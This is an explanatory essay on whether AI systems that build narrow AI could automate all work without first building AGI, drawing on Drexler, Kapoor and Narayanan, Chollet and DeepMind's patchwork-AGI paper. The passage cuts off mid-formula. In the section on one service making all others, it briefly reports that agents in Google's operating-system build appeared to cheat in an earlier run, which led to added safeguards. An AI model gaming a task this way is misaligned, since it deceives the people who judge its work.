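# Could AI that builds narrow AI automate all work?

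## What it means to automate automation

Automation means using machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Someone still has to choose the task, decide what counts as a good result, gather data or materials, build the machine or write the program, test it, put it into use and keep it running. Automating automation means using machines for that work too. If machines could do all of it cheaply for any task, automating a new task would be cheap. Some people argue that every job could eventually be automated this way, without anyone first building a single AI with the whole range of human abilities.

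Partial versions of the idea are old. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run, took over the writing of machine code. Tools for testing and deploying software then took over more of the programmer's job, as the technical publisher O'Reilly points out. Machine learning took over some of the programming itself. In ordinary programming, a person writes a program and the computer applies it to data to get an output. In machine learning, as Domingos describes it in *Twelve Key Ideas In Machine Learning*, the computer takes in data and the desired outputs and produces the program. For example, a learning program can derive a spam filter's rules from messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam, so nobody has to write the rules. People still have to decide to filter spam, mark the messages, and notice when the filter goes wrong.

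### The build steps, for one ordinary task

When a driver reports a crash or a patient sends in a bill, someone at the insurer has to judge how serious the claim is and who should handle it. Automating a job like this takes seven steps: choosing the task, defining success, getting data, building or training the system, testing it, deploying it, and maintaining it.

People choose which task to automate, and they tend to choose a small one. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the researchers built a system for car warranty claims. They did not automate most of the claims process. Their system reads the customer's complaint and the mechanic's diagnosis and writes down the repair that should follow, so that a human adjuster can approve the claim faster. They left out predictions about money, partly because a narrow task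 is easier to supervise and check.

Defining success also takes more human work than one might expect. A program that sorts claims by severity needs a threshold for "severe". The software company DataRobot's guide to this use leaves such thresholds to the business, which may base them on how many claims its adjusters can handle. Definitions are also needed when language models read claim descriptions and fill in fields such as injury type. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) advises insurers to define the fields first, so that the same wording is read the same way in every claim. Mo and colleagues wrote a six-level scale for how closely a predicted repair matched the real one, and counted the top two levels as correct. A machine could propose any of these rules, but whether they are acceptable depends on what the insurer wants, so this step is harder to hand over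 than its small size suggests.

The data usually exists but is messy. Mo and colleagues had about two million past claims from a warranty software company, with notes that mechanics had typed in a hurry. The notes contained shorthand such as "no crank", misspellings, and billing remarks in the middle of a diagnosis. A program cleaned them in five stages, but the researchers first had to work out what needed cleaning and compile a dictionary of the shorthand. Elsewhere in the industry, people do more of this work by hand. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes claims staff and data teams working through the text before actuaries, who estimate an insurer's future costs, can use it.

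Machines already do most of the training. The warranty team fine-tuned an existing language model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), training it further on their own examples. They froze the original parameters and trained a small set of added ones in one pass through the data. People picked the model and the settings, and the computer calculated the values of the added parameters.

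The test results were mixed. On 200 claims that people had checked, the fine-tuned model got 81.5% right. An untuned model of similar size, given written instructions about the format, nearly always produced a usable answer, but only 62% of those answers were right. To test more claims, the team used a commercial language model as a judge, after confirming that its scores roughly tracked human ones. The judge gave low scores to 81 of 1,500 further claims. When people read those 81, they found that a substantial fraction were sound answers that were worded differently or gave a different level of detail. The automatic test was useful, but people still had to establish how far to trust it.

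Insurers seem most cautious about deployment. AI itself is common, but systems that act without waiting for approval are much rarer. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lists claims adjudication at 62% among the areas where health insurers had AI in production. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told regulators in August 2026 that systems acting without approval remained mostly in early pilots, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). He said insurers' most consistent answer about their controls was that a human is in the loop.

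Maintenance never ends. The mix of claims shifts over time. In *The complete guide to claims triage*, the consultancy Milliman warns that these shifts can distort results, so someone has to keep comparing the system's output with actual costs. New cars and new repair methods make old data out of date. The supplier also updates the underlying AI, which can disrupt a system that was working.

### Is the claims office typical?

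People still do much of the work of building AI agents and checking their output. Agents are AI models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor, a browser or a company database. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 systems in use or on trial, across 26 fields. People wrote the agent's instructions in 79% of the surveyed systems, with a language model's help in more than half of those. Only 9% used software that tunes the instructions automatically. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. In the survey, 74% of systems relied on people to check the output.

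*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a separate study of evaluation, found much the same. Practitioners first had to turn "fluffy" ideas of quality into something they could measure. They wanted automatic, scalable tests but mostly relied on their own intuition, user feedback and experts.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed. The human share may well have fallen since. Their observation about feedback should stay accurate for longer. Software builders get feedback quickly, because code either compiles and passes its tests or fails, while an insurance agent's mistakes show up much later, as financial losses or as patients waiting for approval. A machine that builds automations needs a way to find out whether they work, and in many trades that information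 is slow or expensive to get.

### Narrow AI, general models and AGI

The warranty system is narrow AI, which means it is built for one task or a small family of tasks. A general model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is one that people can use for many kinds of task without rebuilding it for each. The two overlap in practice because builders often make a narrow system by fine-tuning a general model or giving it fixed instructions.

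An insurer might therefore hope to skip the training and hand the whole claim to a general model. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests this on 3,780 constructed car, property and health claims. Six models correctly decided whether to pay or refuse in 74% to 80% of cases, compared with about 97% for human experts on a sample. The models scored between 48% and 73% on getting both the decision and the amount right. Most of the six were small or light models, so the strongest ones would probably do better. A language model wrote the test claims, but claims experts defined the logic that determined the correct answers. A general model can remove the training step for many tasks, but someone still has to define success and test for it.

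Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can. Some writers require it to match a typical adult, others the best experts, and some also include physical work. A general model may not be AGI, because it can attempt many kinds of task and still do some of them badly.

### Building automations and self-improvement

A program that sorts claims automates one task. Automating automation would require a system that can take a request to sort claims, build the program itself, and then do the same for payroll or crop inspection. The engineer Eric Drexler describes a version of this, in which AI is a collection of bounded services and one of those services creates new ones.

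A self-improving system differs from one that builds narrow AI because it builds a better version of itself. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes this kind of system, an AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. A system could have one ability without the other. It could build a thousand narrow programs without getting any better at building them, while an AI that designs better AI models might never automate work such as processing insurance claims.

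They can also reinforce each other. The online essay *AI development as the first fully-automated job* argues that once AI development runs without people, other jobs can follow, since AI is the tool for automating them. The essay says two things could slow this down. Current methods need a lot of data, which may take time to get, and workers who know a job may stall when asked to help automate it. Both problems concern the data step, and a more capable builder would not automatically overcome either.

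### Three claims about full automation

Full automation of work here means that machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people, which is close to the definition in surveys of AI researchers. People often conflate three claims about it: that machines could be built for every job, that they would be cheaper than people, and that they would replace people.

Technical possibility does not settle cost. Samothrakis (2018), in *Viewpoint*, gives the example of jobs in mining and textiles where automation is possible but labour is so cheap that replacing anyone is pointless. Cost also depends on how often a task comes up. Suppose that sorting a claim by hand costs *w*, that a machine does it for *r*, upkeep included, and that building the machine costs *B*. Building pays once the number of claims *n* satisfies

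*n* > *B* / (*w* − *r*), provided that *w* is greater than *r*.

If, for illustration, a claim costs $5 to handle by hand and $1 by machine, and the machine costs $400,000 to build, the insurer needs more than 100,000 claims to come out ahead. If the machine cost $4,000 to build, it would need more than 1,000. The main economic attraction of automating automation is that cheaper building could make rare and local tasks worth automating, where today only common ones are. Cheaper building doesn't help with tasks where running the machine costs more than paying a person, unless cheaper maintenance also lowers *r*.

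A machine that costs less than a worker does not necessarily eliminate office jobs. Insurance Journal's *State Farm to Increase Claims Workforce by 3,000* (2026) reports that the US insurer, which handles nearly 11 million claims a year, plans to increase its claims staff of 30,000 by about a tenth through 2027. State Farm cites growth, more complicated claims, new vehicle technology, changing repairs and severe weather. One firm's hiring plan is weak evidence about what machines could do, but it illustrates that employment also depends on demand, and on whether customers or managers want a person involved or the law requires one.

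### The question and the evidence

Could AI that builds, tests and maintains narrow systems automate all work without anyone first building AGI? This is mainly a question about possibility and cost, and whether employers would then replace people is a separate one. A convincing case for yes would have to show that AI can do every step of building these systems, because any step that still needs people limits how quickly and cheaply new automations can appear. It would also have to cover jobs where data is scarce, results take years to come in, or the work is physical.

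Six kinds of evidence bear on this, and they are good for different things.

- Economic models, such as those that Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review, can show what would follow if machines did essentially all work, but not whether such machines are possible.
- Controlled tests of AI that builds AI can show which build steps it manages, usually after people have chosen the task and the score.
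- The industrial record can show how far machines that make machines have got in practice, and where people stayed necessary.
- AI companies' own practice can show how much of the work passes to machines in a trade with skilled builders and quick feedback, though much of the information comes from the companies themselves.
- Measurements of real jobs can show how much paid work AI can do now. They have to go beyond standard test tasks, which Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate the automation of jobs.
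- Forecasts can show what informed people expect and how widely they disagree.

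## The argument that AI services could come to cover all work

Eric Drexler has made the fullest case that bounded systems could together automate all work. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues against a picture common in writing about AI risk, in which a single agent keeps improving itself until it outdoes people at everything. He thought this picture ignored how engineers make AI. They do research, build components, train a system for some use, and then offer what it does, such as translating a sentence or recognising a face. Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program.

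Applied to work in general, his argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Making AI consists of many distinct tasks, such as devising training methods, writing tests and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything.
2. Machines can take over these tasks bit by bit.
3. Developing a new service is itself a service. Once machines provide it, people can order a system for a task that no existing system handles.
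4. Therefore the range of human tasks that AI services cover can keep growing toward completeness, and no system has to modify itself along the way.

Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. He describes the coverage as "asymptotically" comprehensive, meaning that it approaches completeness with no particular date at which the last task is automated.

Drexler's evidence in 2019 was modest. Researchers had software for tuning the settings of a training run, discovering better learning rules, and designing parts of neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on large numbers of adjustable parameters). In each case, people had defined the range of options that the software searched. Drexler expected that defining new ranges and having fundamentally new ideas would depend on human insight for some time. He argued that automating the routine work could still speed up everything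 else, because much progress comes from trying out how slightly new ideas work together.

Drexler's list of what a service developer has to do is close to the build steps for the insurance system: understand what people care about, interpret their request, suggest designs, ask for clarification, build and test the system, monitor it, and upgrade it in response to feedback. The list doesn't include getting data as a separate step, although Drexler mentions elsewhere that AI already helped prepare training sets. This omission matters a good deal for a job that nobody has recorded, though hardly at all for an insurer with two million old claims.

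### Tiling task-space

To explain how thousands of narrow systems would behave like one broad one, Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Summarising a mechanic's notes about a car is near summarising notes about a truck, and far from playing Go. Each service covers a patch of this space, like a tile on a floor, and more versatile services are larger tiles. A gap between tiles is a task that no service handles yet.

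The picture also suggests a mechanism. A program can convert a description of a task into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and do the same for every available service. It then measures how closely the task's vector *t* and a service's vector *s* point in the same direction:

similarity(*t*, *s*) = (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|)

The result is 1 when the two directions match exactly, and it is usually close to 0 when the vectors are unrelated and have many dimensions. The program sends the task to the service with the highest score. Drexler imagines vectors that record the kind of task (vision, planning, language), the subject (a city street, a desert, the surface of Mars), the form of the output, and practical limits such as speed and size. Matching at this scale was already feasible, since Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, was using a similar method to recommend products across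 billions of items and customers.

When no existing service is close enough to a task, the task goes to a service that makes services. The cheapest option is to adapt a system built for a similar task. If that fails, a more general learning system can train a new one, given data and computing time. Drexler's next fallback is full AI research and development, which would search through designs, training methods and data sets until something worked. Each fallback covers a wider range of tasks but costs more on first use. This is the building cost *B* in the earlier break-even formula, so services could in principle cover a rare task that wouldn't be worth paying to automate.

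Real jobs also need someone to combine the pieces. Drexler treats this coordination as one more service, modelled on the human organisation. A chemical company can do what no one person could because it employs chemists, accountants, engineers and salespeople, whose specialised knowledge overlaps very little, and managers who know only some of what each of them knows. He found a small-scale version inside a translation system of the time. One component passed fragments of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands, and these networks specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects.

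The tiling picture explains how narrow services could together cover a broad range of tasks, but it can't establish that every gap can be filled. The similarity score is useful only if a close match predicts success, and someone has to measure how well many services do on many tasks to establish that. A new kind of task has no such measurements. Two tasks can also have similar descriptions but differ in what makes one of them hard. For example, sorting a claim and deciding a disputed one use the same documents, but deciding the disputed one is harder.

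### Why the builder can be separate from what it builds

Drexler thinks people use the word "intelligence" for two different abilities, learning and performing. They call a child intelligent for learning fast and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who could no longer form new long-term memories could still solve those problems. Software developers routinely separate the two abilities by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that does its job without learning anything further.

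If a system can do one job without being able to learn others, covering all work would require a competent system for each task and some process that produces such systems. No single system would need to have mastered every task or be able to learn them all.

He separates development from use for similar reasons. A translation program doesn't need to contain the software that builds translation programs. The developer can use far more computing power and time than any single translation would justify. It can also pool experience. For example, one development centre can learn from the millions of miles that a fleet of self-driving cars covers in a day, then send the improved software to every car. And if a product stays fixed after release, people can test it thoroughly beforehand.

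In this argument, AI technology as a whole improves without any individual system modifying itself. One set of tools produces better tools, people or programs test them, and the better tools replace the old ones.

The separation fits some jobs better than others. A translation request includes everything needed to complete it, but a new office manager spends months learning who is reliable, which rules people ignore and what the director really wants, and that learning is much of the job. Drexler's scheme can accommodate such a job because it allows for services that adapt as they work. But the more a job depends on learning in place, the less the service that does it resembles a fixed product built in advance.

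### What language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023, Drexler judged that his abstract account of AI development still fitted well, even though the technology had gone in a direction he had not anticipated.

Several parts had held up. Developers were using language models to write training data for other language models and to give the feedback that shaped their behaviour, so AI was helping to develop AI without any system modifying itself. The distinction between learning and competence also looked stronger, since a language model acquires a great deal of knowledge from text without acting in the world. He cautioned that the fast, almost fully automated basic research he had discussed in 2019 had not arrived.

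He also conceded that one general technology was now translating, summarising, answering medical questions and writing code, where he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. In 2019 he had argued that packing broad abilities into one system would add complexity for little benefit. He thought language models weakened that argument considerably, though not decisively. Because of them, he also thought general-purpose agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. But he observed that people still specialise these models for particular roles, because doing so makes them cheaper, better and more reliable. He saw a general model as a good starting point for making narrow ones.

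I think general models have made it easier to build AI services that cover all work, but have removed part of the proposal's appeal. Covering a new task used to require training a new system, and now it may require writing a page of instructions. But if a general model runs most of the services and also builds them, "narrow AI" describes the services better than the process that makes them. This route could still lead to full automation without any single system that does everything well (some writers call general ability spread across a network of agents "patchwork AGI"), but it would be harder to present as a way to avoid needing broadly capable AI.

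*The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler's later restatement, incorporates this point. Its first example is the mathematics of training neural networks. A computer needs formulas for how each parameter affects the error, and researchers once had to do the tedious work of deriving and programming these by hand for every family of models. Then Theano, a software library, and its successors automated the mathematics. This allowed many more people to build neural networks and, together with large data sets and fast graphics chips, set off the deep learning boom. Drexler sees similar reductions in labor and computing now in many parts of the work at once. For instance, better methods for choosing training settings often need a tenth or less of the computing that trying every combination would take.

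The later version gives language models roles that used to need a person: understanding what someone wants, proposing a solution, using tools and reviewing the results. Drexler acknowledges that relieving one bottleneck brings only a small gain, but writes that relieving all of them would be a revolution. He has also become more confident that research tasks will be completely automated, and treats only the timing as uncertain. His confidence rests on the stated assumption that AI will eventually match people across technical fields. The examples of time saved make this assumption more plausible, but we would also expect to see a long series of labour-saving tools if some work always needed people.

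### The ladder of generality

Two computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan, expect much slower change based on a similar reading of history. Their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. The early rungs are machines wired for one kind of calculation and then machines that anyone can reprogram. The higher rungs include machine learning and general models that respond to written instructions. Drexler's story about Theano would fit well on this ladder.

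Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, presents the ladder as an image of slow progress that is full of friction, tied to human society, and impossible to speed up by buying more chips. Progress is slow because of steps the ladder leaves out. Each rung makes it easier to get a computer to perform a task, but somebody then has to turn that ability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adjust. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same work, lists limits on speed at each of these stages. Factories, for example, had to reorganise before they benefited much from electricity. In one estimate on the slides, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, so the exact figures matter less than the gap they show between trying a tool and doing one's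 work with it.

The two sides disagree most directly about learning from systems in use. Drexler sees an advantage for AI services because a developer can pool data from all of them. In his slides, Narayanan argues that depending on this data slows innovation. He says models have already learned what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing, so innovation has to wait for adoption. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades. A fleet can gather millions of miles of data a day only after regulators and customers allow it on the road, and they first want evidence of safety, which comes partly from miles on the road. I find Narayanan more convincing for work where mistakes hurt people, and Drexler more convincing for work that a program can easily practise in private, such as writing code.

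Scott Alexander considers it central whether AI that improves itself would break through these limits. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent, and in his response to the normal-technology essay he was surprised that it barely discussed self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they left it out because it would not change their conclusion. They argue that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI are largely outside the AI, so a better technical design doesn't remove them. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious. O'Reilly also quotes Narayanan as saying he does not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual pattern.

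This reply is strong for some bottlenecks and weak for others. Much of what slows the adoption of a new system is itself work, such as connecting it to old software, writing the safety case and training the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor mention OpenAI engineers who help the tractor maker John Deere and its farmers use AI. Drexler would say, reasonably, that jobs like these are tasks too, and that AI services could take them over. That answer doesn't work for a legislature that must vote, or a drug trial that must run for five years to measure survival. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in 2025 that the AI community was nowhere close to self-improving AI. That judgement about the technology could go out of date even if their point about institutions remains true.

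Drexler is mainly describing what AI services could come to cover, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly describing how long a capability takes to change the economy, which their slides put at decades. Someone could accept that timetable and still believe that machines will eventually be able to do every job. The more serious conflict is over how reliable the systems are. Narayanan lists the gap between what a model can do and what it does dependably among the limits on making products, a stage that comes well before anyone tries to reorganise an office. If that gap persists for some kinds of work, AI services won't cover them, however long customers wait.

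### Does AI development divide into tasks?

This premise seems right as a description of how people work now, since they already divide the work among specialists. Whether the pieces stay separate when machines do them is an empirical question. The car warranty team, for example, learned how far to trust its automatic judge only by reading the answers the judge had given low scores. A person who both builds and tests a system easily carries such a lesson from one task to the other, but separate services need some way to notice the lesson and pass it on.

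Drexler would reply that loosely connected human teams routinely manage this, and that the coordinating service can be as capable as it needs to be. That is fair, but it moves much of the difficulty into that service.

### Can machines take over all of those tasks?

The claim that machines can do every task in AI development is empirical, and the argument in Drexler's report supports it less than a quick reading suggests. Drexler supposes that advances in AI will allow the gradual automation of all human tasks, notes that the parts of AI research people still do are human tasks, and concludes that AI will allow the gradual automation of all AI research. The reasoning is valid, and it served his purpose, which was to persuade people who already expected very advanced AI that it needn't come from a self-improving agent. But it assumes that AI can automate all human tasks, so it provides no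 evidence that this is true.

An argument from the other direction would have to start with evidence that machines can do AI research, then show that this enables them to do everything else. Both steps need observation. Drexler also expects people working on AI development to move over time from technical work toward describing tasks and judging performance. If people always kept those two jobs, automation could become very cheap but would never be complete.

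### Can one service make all the others?

Making a service is almost by definition a service, because a client asks for something and a provider delivers it. I think the argument depends mostly on the more substantive claim that such a provider could build a service for any task.

A case from May 2026 shows that progress can be uneven across the build steps. Google reported that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, point out that by Google's own account the prompt grew to many thousands of lines. Agents in an earlier run had also appeared to cheat, so Google's team added safeguards and ran the task again. Google did not publish the prompt, so outsiders can't tell how much human effort went into it. Simple operating systems are also a common student project, with many examples online. Even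 so, the price of the programming had fallen so far that specifying the job and preventing cheating may well have cost more.

For other work, a builder would have much less data to learn from. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this difficulty in his 2020 essay series *AGI Safety from First Principles*. Training a system directly on a task works well when the task is easy to specify and data is plentiful. But a chief executive's decisions depend on the industry, the staff, the company's history and events in the wider world, and nobody can run a company ten thousand times to see which strategies succeed. Ngo expected AI to do such jobs by applying abilities it had learned on other tasks.

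Drexler's framework suggests dividing an executive's job among several services. One could forecast sales, another could draft the speech and a third could check the contract. This would make executives far more productive, but Drexler expects senior people to keep the strategic decisions for themselves, so it would not automate all work. A general model with broad knowledge of business is a better answer to the shortage of data. However, it is also very close to what Ngo had in mind, because it would use general ability to do what training for the specific task could not.

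### Does coverage approach completeness?

The part of the conclusion about self-modification is well supported, because the process doesn't require a system to rewrite itself, and engineers already improve AI by building new versions with separate tools. It is less certain that companies will prefer separate, bounded services. If one general agent is cheaper or easier to manage, they have a reason to build it, and Drexler accepted in 2023 that such agents would probably be built.

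It is more doubtful that coverage would approach 100%, because its growth can level off. Suppose each round of development automates half of the remaining tasks. Coverage goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, and passes 99.9% after ten rounds. Now suppose a tenth of all tasks are permanently out of reach, and each round automates half of the remaining tasks within reach. Coverage goes from 45% to 67.5% to about 79%, and levels off just below 90%. The two paths in this invented example look much the same in the early rounds, so people measuring progress then would not know which one they were on.

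Drexler himself gives one reason to expect that some work would be left for people. He thinks basic AI research could run fast with little human guidance, because it produces better components that don't directly affect anyone. But applications, such as systems that treat patients or design bridges, have to do what particular people want, so he regards strong human guidance as part of developing them. Nearly all paid work falls under applications. He expects AI to reduce the burden by learning from books, news and law what people tend to approve of, and asking them only when it is unsure. That could cut the guidance needed for each new system to a few minutes, but people would still have a great many decisions to make across every task in an economy.

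## Whether this would be general intelligence by another route

In December 2020, participants in an online discussion looked for technologies other than AGI that could make the world economy double in under eight years, which requires growth of about 9% a year. One participant suggested fully automated manufacturing, in which machines also build the factories. That would plausibly require advanced AI, but not AI with the full range of human abilities. The person who had asked the question objected that a general AI might be easier to build than a vast number of narrow ones, that tools for automating automation would probably also help people build AGI, and that anyone who had all those narrow systems could combine them into an AGI.

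The same objections apply to Drexler's AI services. If the objections hold, either AGI would arrive before narrow systems had automated all work, or the narrow systems that automated all work would together amount to AGI.

### Would AGI arrive before the last narrow system?

The case for building one general AI is that tasks are numerous and varied, many are intellectually hard, and a separate project for each would repeat the work of building an AI. Another participant replied that engineers automated most mechanical work by building many different machines, each suited to its job, without needing a "universal actuator" that could make any movement. Software, on this view, could take over mental work in the same way.

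The questioner liked the comparison and agreed that narrow AI could in principle automate everything, or almost everything. But general machines do some physical jobs. A pickup truck, for example, can travel over many kinds of terrain and carry almost any load. Engines are more general still, since manufacturers make them in bulk and put them in cars, aircraft and stationary machinery. The questioner suggested that pre-trained AI models might be like engines. Later developments support this, since companies now train a few general models and build them into many narrow products. The general component turned out to be easier to build, although people still do a lot of work to turn it into something an insurer can use.

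The objection about tools is harder to answer. Building AGI requires automating only the jobs that go into AI research, so a good enough set of automation tools would probably lead to AGI before it had automated all other work. The comparison with physical machines fails here. Design is the hard part of inventing both a humanoid robot and AGI. Specialised physical machines don't help much with design, but it is the kind of mental work that AI tools take over.

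One participant in the discussion replied that machines might run production and build factories while people kept design and management. Manufacturing could then be automated without AGI, though the participant allowed that AGI might come first in practice. But this would not automate all work, since design and management are work too. A better reply would be that tools can speed up familiar engineering without supplying whatever new ideas AGI might need. Narrow automation could then last a long time before AGI, but how long would depend on how much of AI research is familiar engineering.

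*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a follow-up by the same questioner, takes the point about tools further. It describes research tools that improve one another so quickly that several better generations of inventions exist by the time one has spread through the economy. It also leaves open whether the important AI skills will arrive together or years apart. If they arrive together, there would be hardly any period in which narrow systems did most work before AGI existed.

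Nobody in the discussion fully answered the idea of linking the narrow systems together. The closest reply was that whether almost all tasks could be automated without AGI depends on how one defines AGI.

### Is a builder of any narrow AI already general?

Some definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do now, and others on what it can learn to do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the best-known definitions this way. OpenAI's is of the first kind: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." By that standard, narrow systems that together did all paid work better than people would qualify as AGI if judged as a whole, although no single program among them would.

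The AI researcher François Chollet proposed the main definition based on learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks were from those it had met before. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can increase it by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying more training data.

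His extreme example is a lookup table that stores many situations with the right action for each. In a new situation, it finds the closest stored one and copies that action. With unlimited data, it could master any video game. But it could not play a game it had no data for, and mastering one game would not help it with the next.

Chollet also describes an engineer who solves one type of IQ puzzle and writes the solution down as a program. The program scores well, but he regards it as no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. He attributes the intelligence to the engineer, who could have done the same for many other unfamiliar problems. Automating automation replaces this engineer with a machine. In Chollet's terms, the warranty-claims program would be as narrow as if an engineer had written it, and a test of general intelligence would have to assess the machine that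 built it.

The two approaches give different answers for several systems that people might build:

| System | Judged by what it can do | Judged by how efficiently it learns |
|---|---|---|
| One program that sorts insurance claims | Narrow | Narrow |
| A finished library of programs for every existing job, with no builder | General, taken as a whole | Not general |
| A builder that needs millions of examples for each job | General once it has covered every job | Weak |
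| A builder that can learn any job from a few examples but has not started | Not yet general | General |

The builder that needs a lot of data best fits the phrase "all work without AGI", but it is also the least likely to automate every job. It would do well at sorting claims and badly at running a company, where relevant experience is scarce and can't be repeated. Jobs also change, so a finished library of narrow systems would go out of date unless something kept learning. A builder that could handle both scarce experience and changing jobs, with no more help than a new employee needs, would be general by Chollet's definition or close to it.

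Simulation and AI-written data might let an inefficient learner cover much more work than this suggests. Chollet accepts that adding data is a fair strategy when the goal is skill at a particular task, which is usually what an employer wants. But somebody has to check that the simulated job resembles the real one, and that can require the missing data.

Both kinds of definition are hard to apply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet them, and that Chollet's approach can be too narrow. His ARC-AGI tests use abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorising, so a high score might show a talent for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

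Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" because people are specialists too. Magnus Carlsen plays superb chess for a human, yet ordinary computers beat him easily. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. This dispute matters less for the automation of work than it might seem, because people already do the jobs in question, and a machine can replace every accountant without being able to solve most possible problems.

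They propose instead to aim for AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Such an AI would be close to a machine that builds a narrow AI for whatever task comes up, although they would not call it AGI.

### AGI as a patchwork of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop the idea of combining narrow systems in more detail and call it patchwork AGI. By AGI they mean a system that can perform any task people can routinely perform. They hypothesize that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They cite Drexler's services as a precedent.

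One example is a network of agents that writes a financial report. A coordinating agent asks another agent to search for market news and company filings. A document specialist extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. An agent that can run code then analyses the trends, and the coordinator writes the summary. The network can produce the report even though no single agent could.

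The example explains the mechanism well, but it is weak evidence that a network is needed. A single general model with a search tool, a document reader and a place to run code can do all these steps. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents in a network may be copies of one model. The apparent team of specialists may then be one general system with several sets of instructions.

Their economic argument would hold even if a single model could do every task. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. If the top models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Demand would then support a large market of specialists, and much of the progress would come from better ways to send each task to the right one. Shared standards already let agents find and use one another's tools. Widespread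 use would still depend on the cost of fitting agents into existing businesses, and Tomašev and colleagues expect this to determine how soon a patchwork AGI could emerge.

It might be hard to tell when a network of narrow AIs had become a general intelligence. A developer can test a single model before release, but a network that forms between companies is never released, so there is no obvious point at which to test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental work. They would track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a much better coordinator.

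A fair test would give the single agent the same tools and budget as the network. Otherwise, almost any useful division of labour would look like a new form of intelligence. Breadth is better evidence of general intelligence than teamwork is, because a network that only writes financial reports is still narrow.

In a weaker version of the hypothesis, AI agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and they hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical ones. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as a form of patchwork AGI, but it would not fully automate work, and millions of people might still have jobs. Elsewhere, Tomašev and colleagues describe a mature economy of agents in which these roles are nearly reversed, and people mainly coordinate and verify. So a network could meet some definition of AGI well before machines could do every job.

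### What the No Free Lunch theorem shows about specialists

Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that many specialists are better than one general model. They usually begin with the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with all problems equally likely.

For example, suppose a program has been told whether two emails are spam and must guess whether a third is. If every combination of labels is equally likely, the first two labels carry no information about the third, so any method will be right half the time.

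Real spam resembles other spam, so the theorem's assumption fails for real email. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this point through compression, which means shortening a description of data without losing information. Almost no data drawn from the theorem's uniform mixture will compress much, while real data sets compress a great deal. Neural networks also tend to be biased toward simple patterns, which suits such data. Even the biases of networks designed for images proved useful on tables of unrelated data. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats the others on every conceivable problem, but it leaves open the possibility of a single learner that is good at all the jobs people do.

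Liao, Li and colleagues open *Position* (2026) with the theorem but accept that real tasks have structure. They give two mathematical arguments that systems of cooperating agents are a better path to AGI than scaling up one model.

One of these, which they call the Average Trap, is that if each task has its own best parameter settings, a single model trained on all the tasks ends up with a compromise and does worse on each task than a specialist would. The further the compromise is from a task's best settings, the worse the model does on that task.

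The other argument is about data. Let *D* be the number of dimensions needed to describe all the tasks together, *d* the number needed for the hardest single task, *K* the number of agents and *N* the number of training examples. Leaving out constants, Liao and colleagues estimate the errors as

single model: *N*^(−1/*D*)

agents: *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*)

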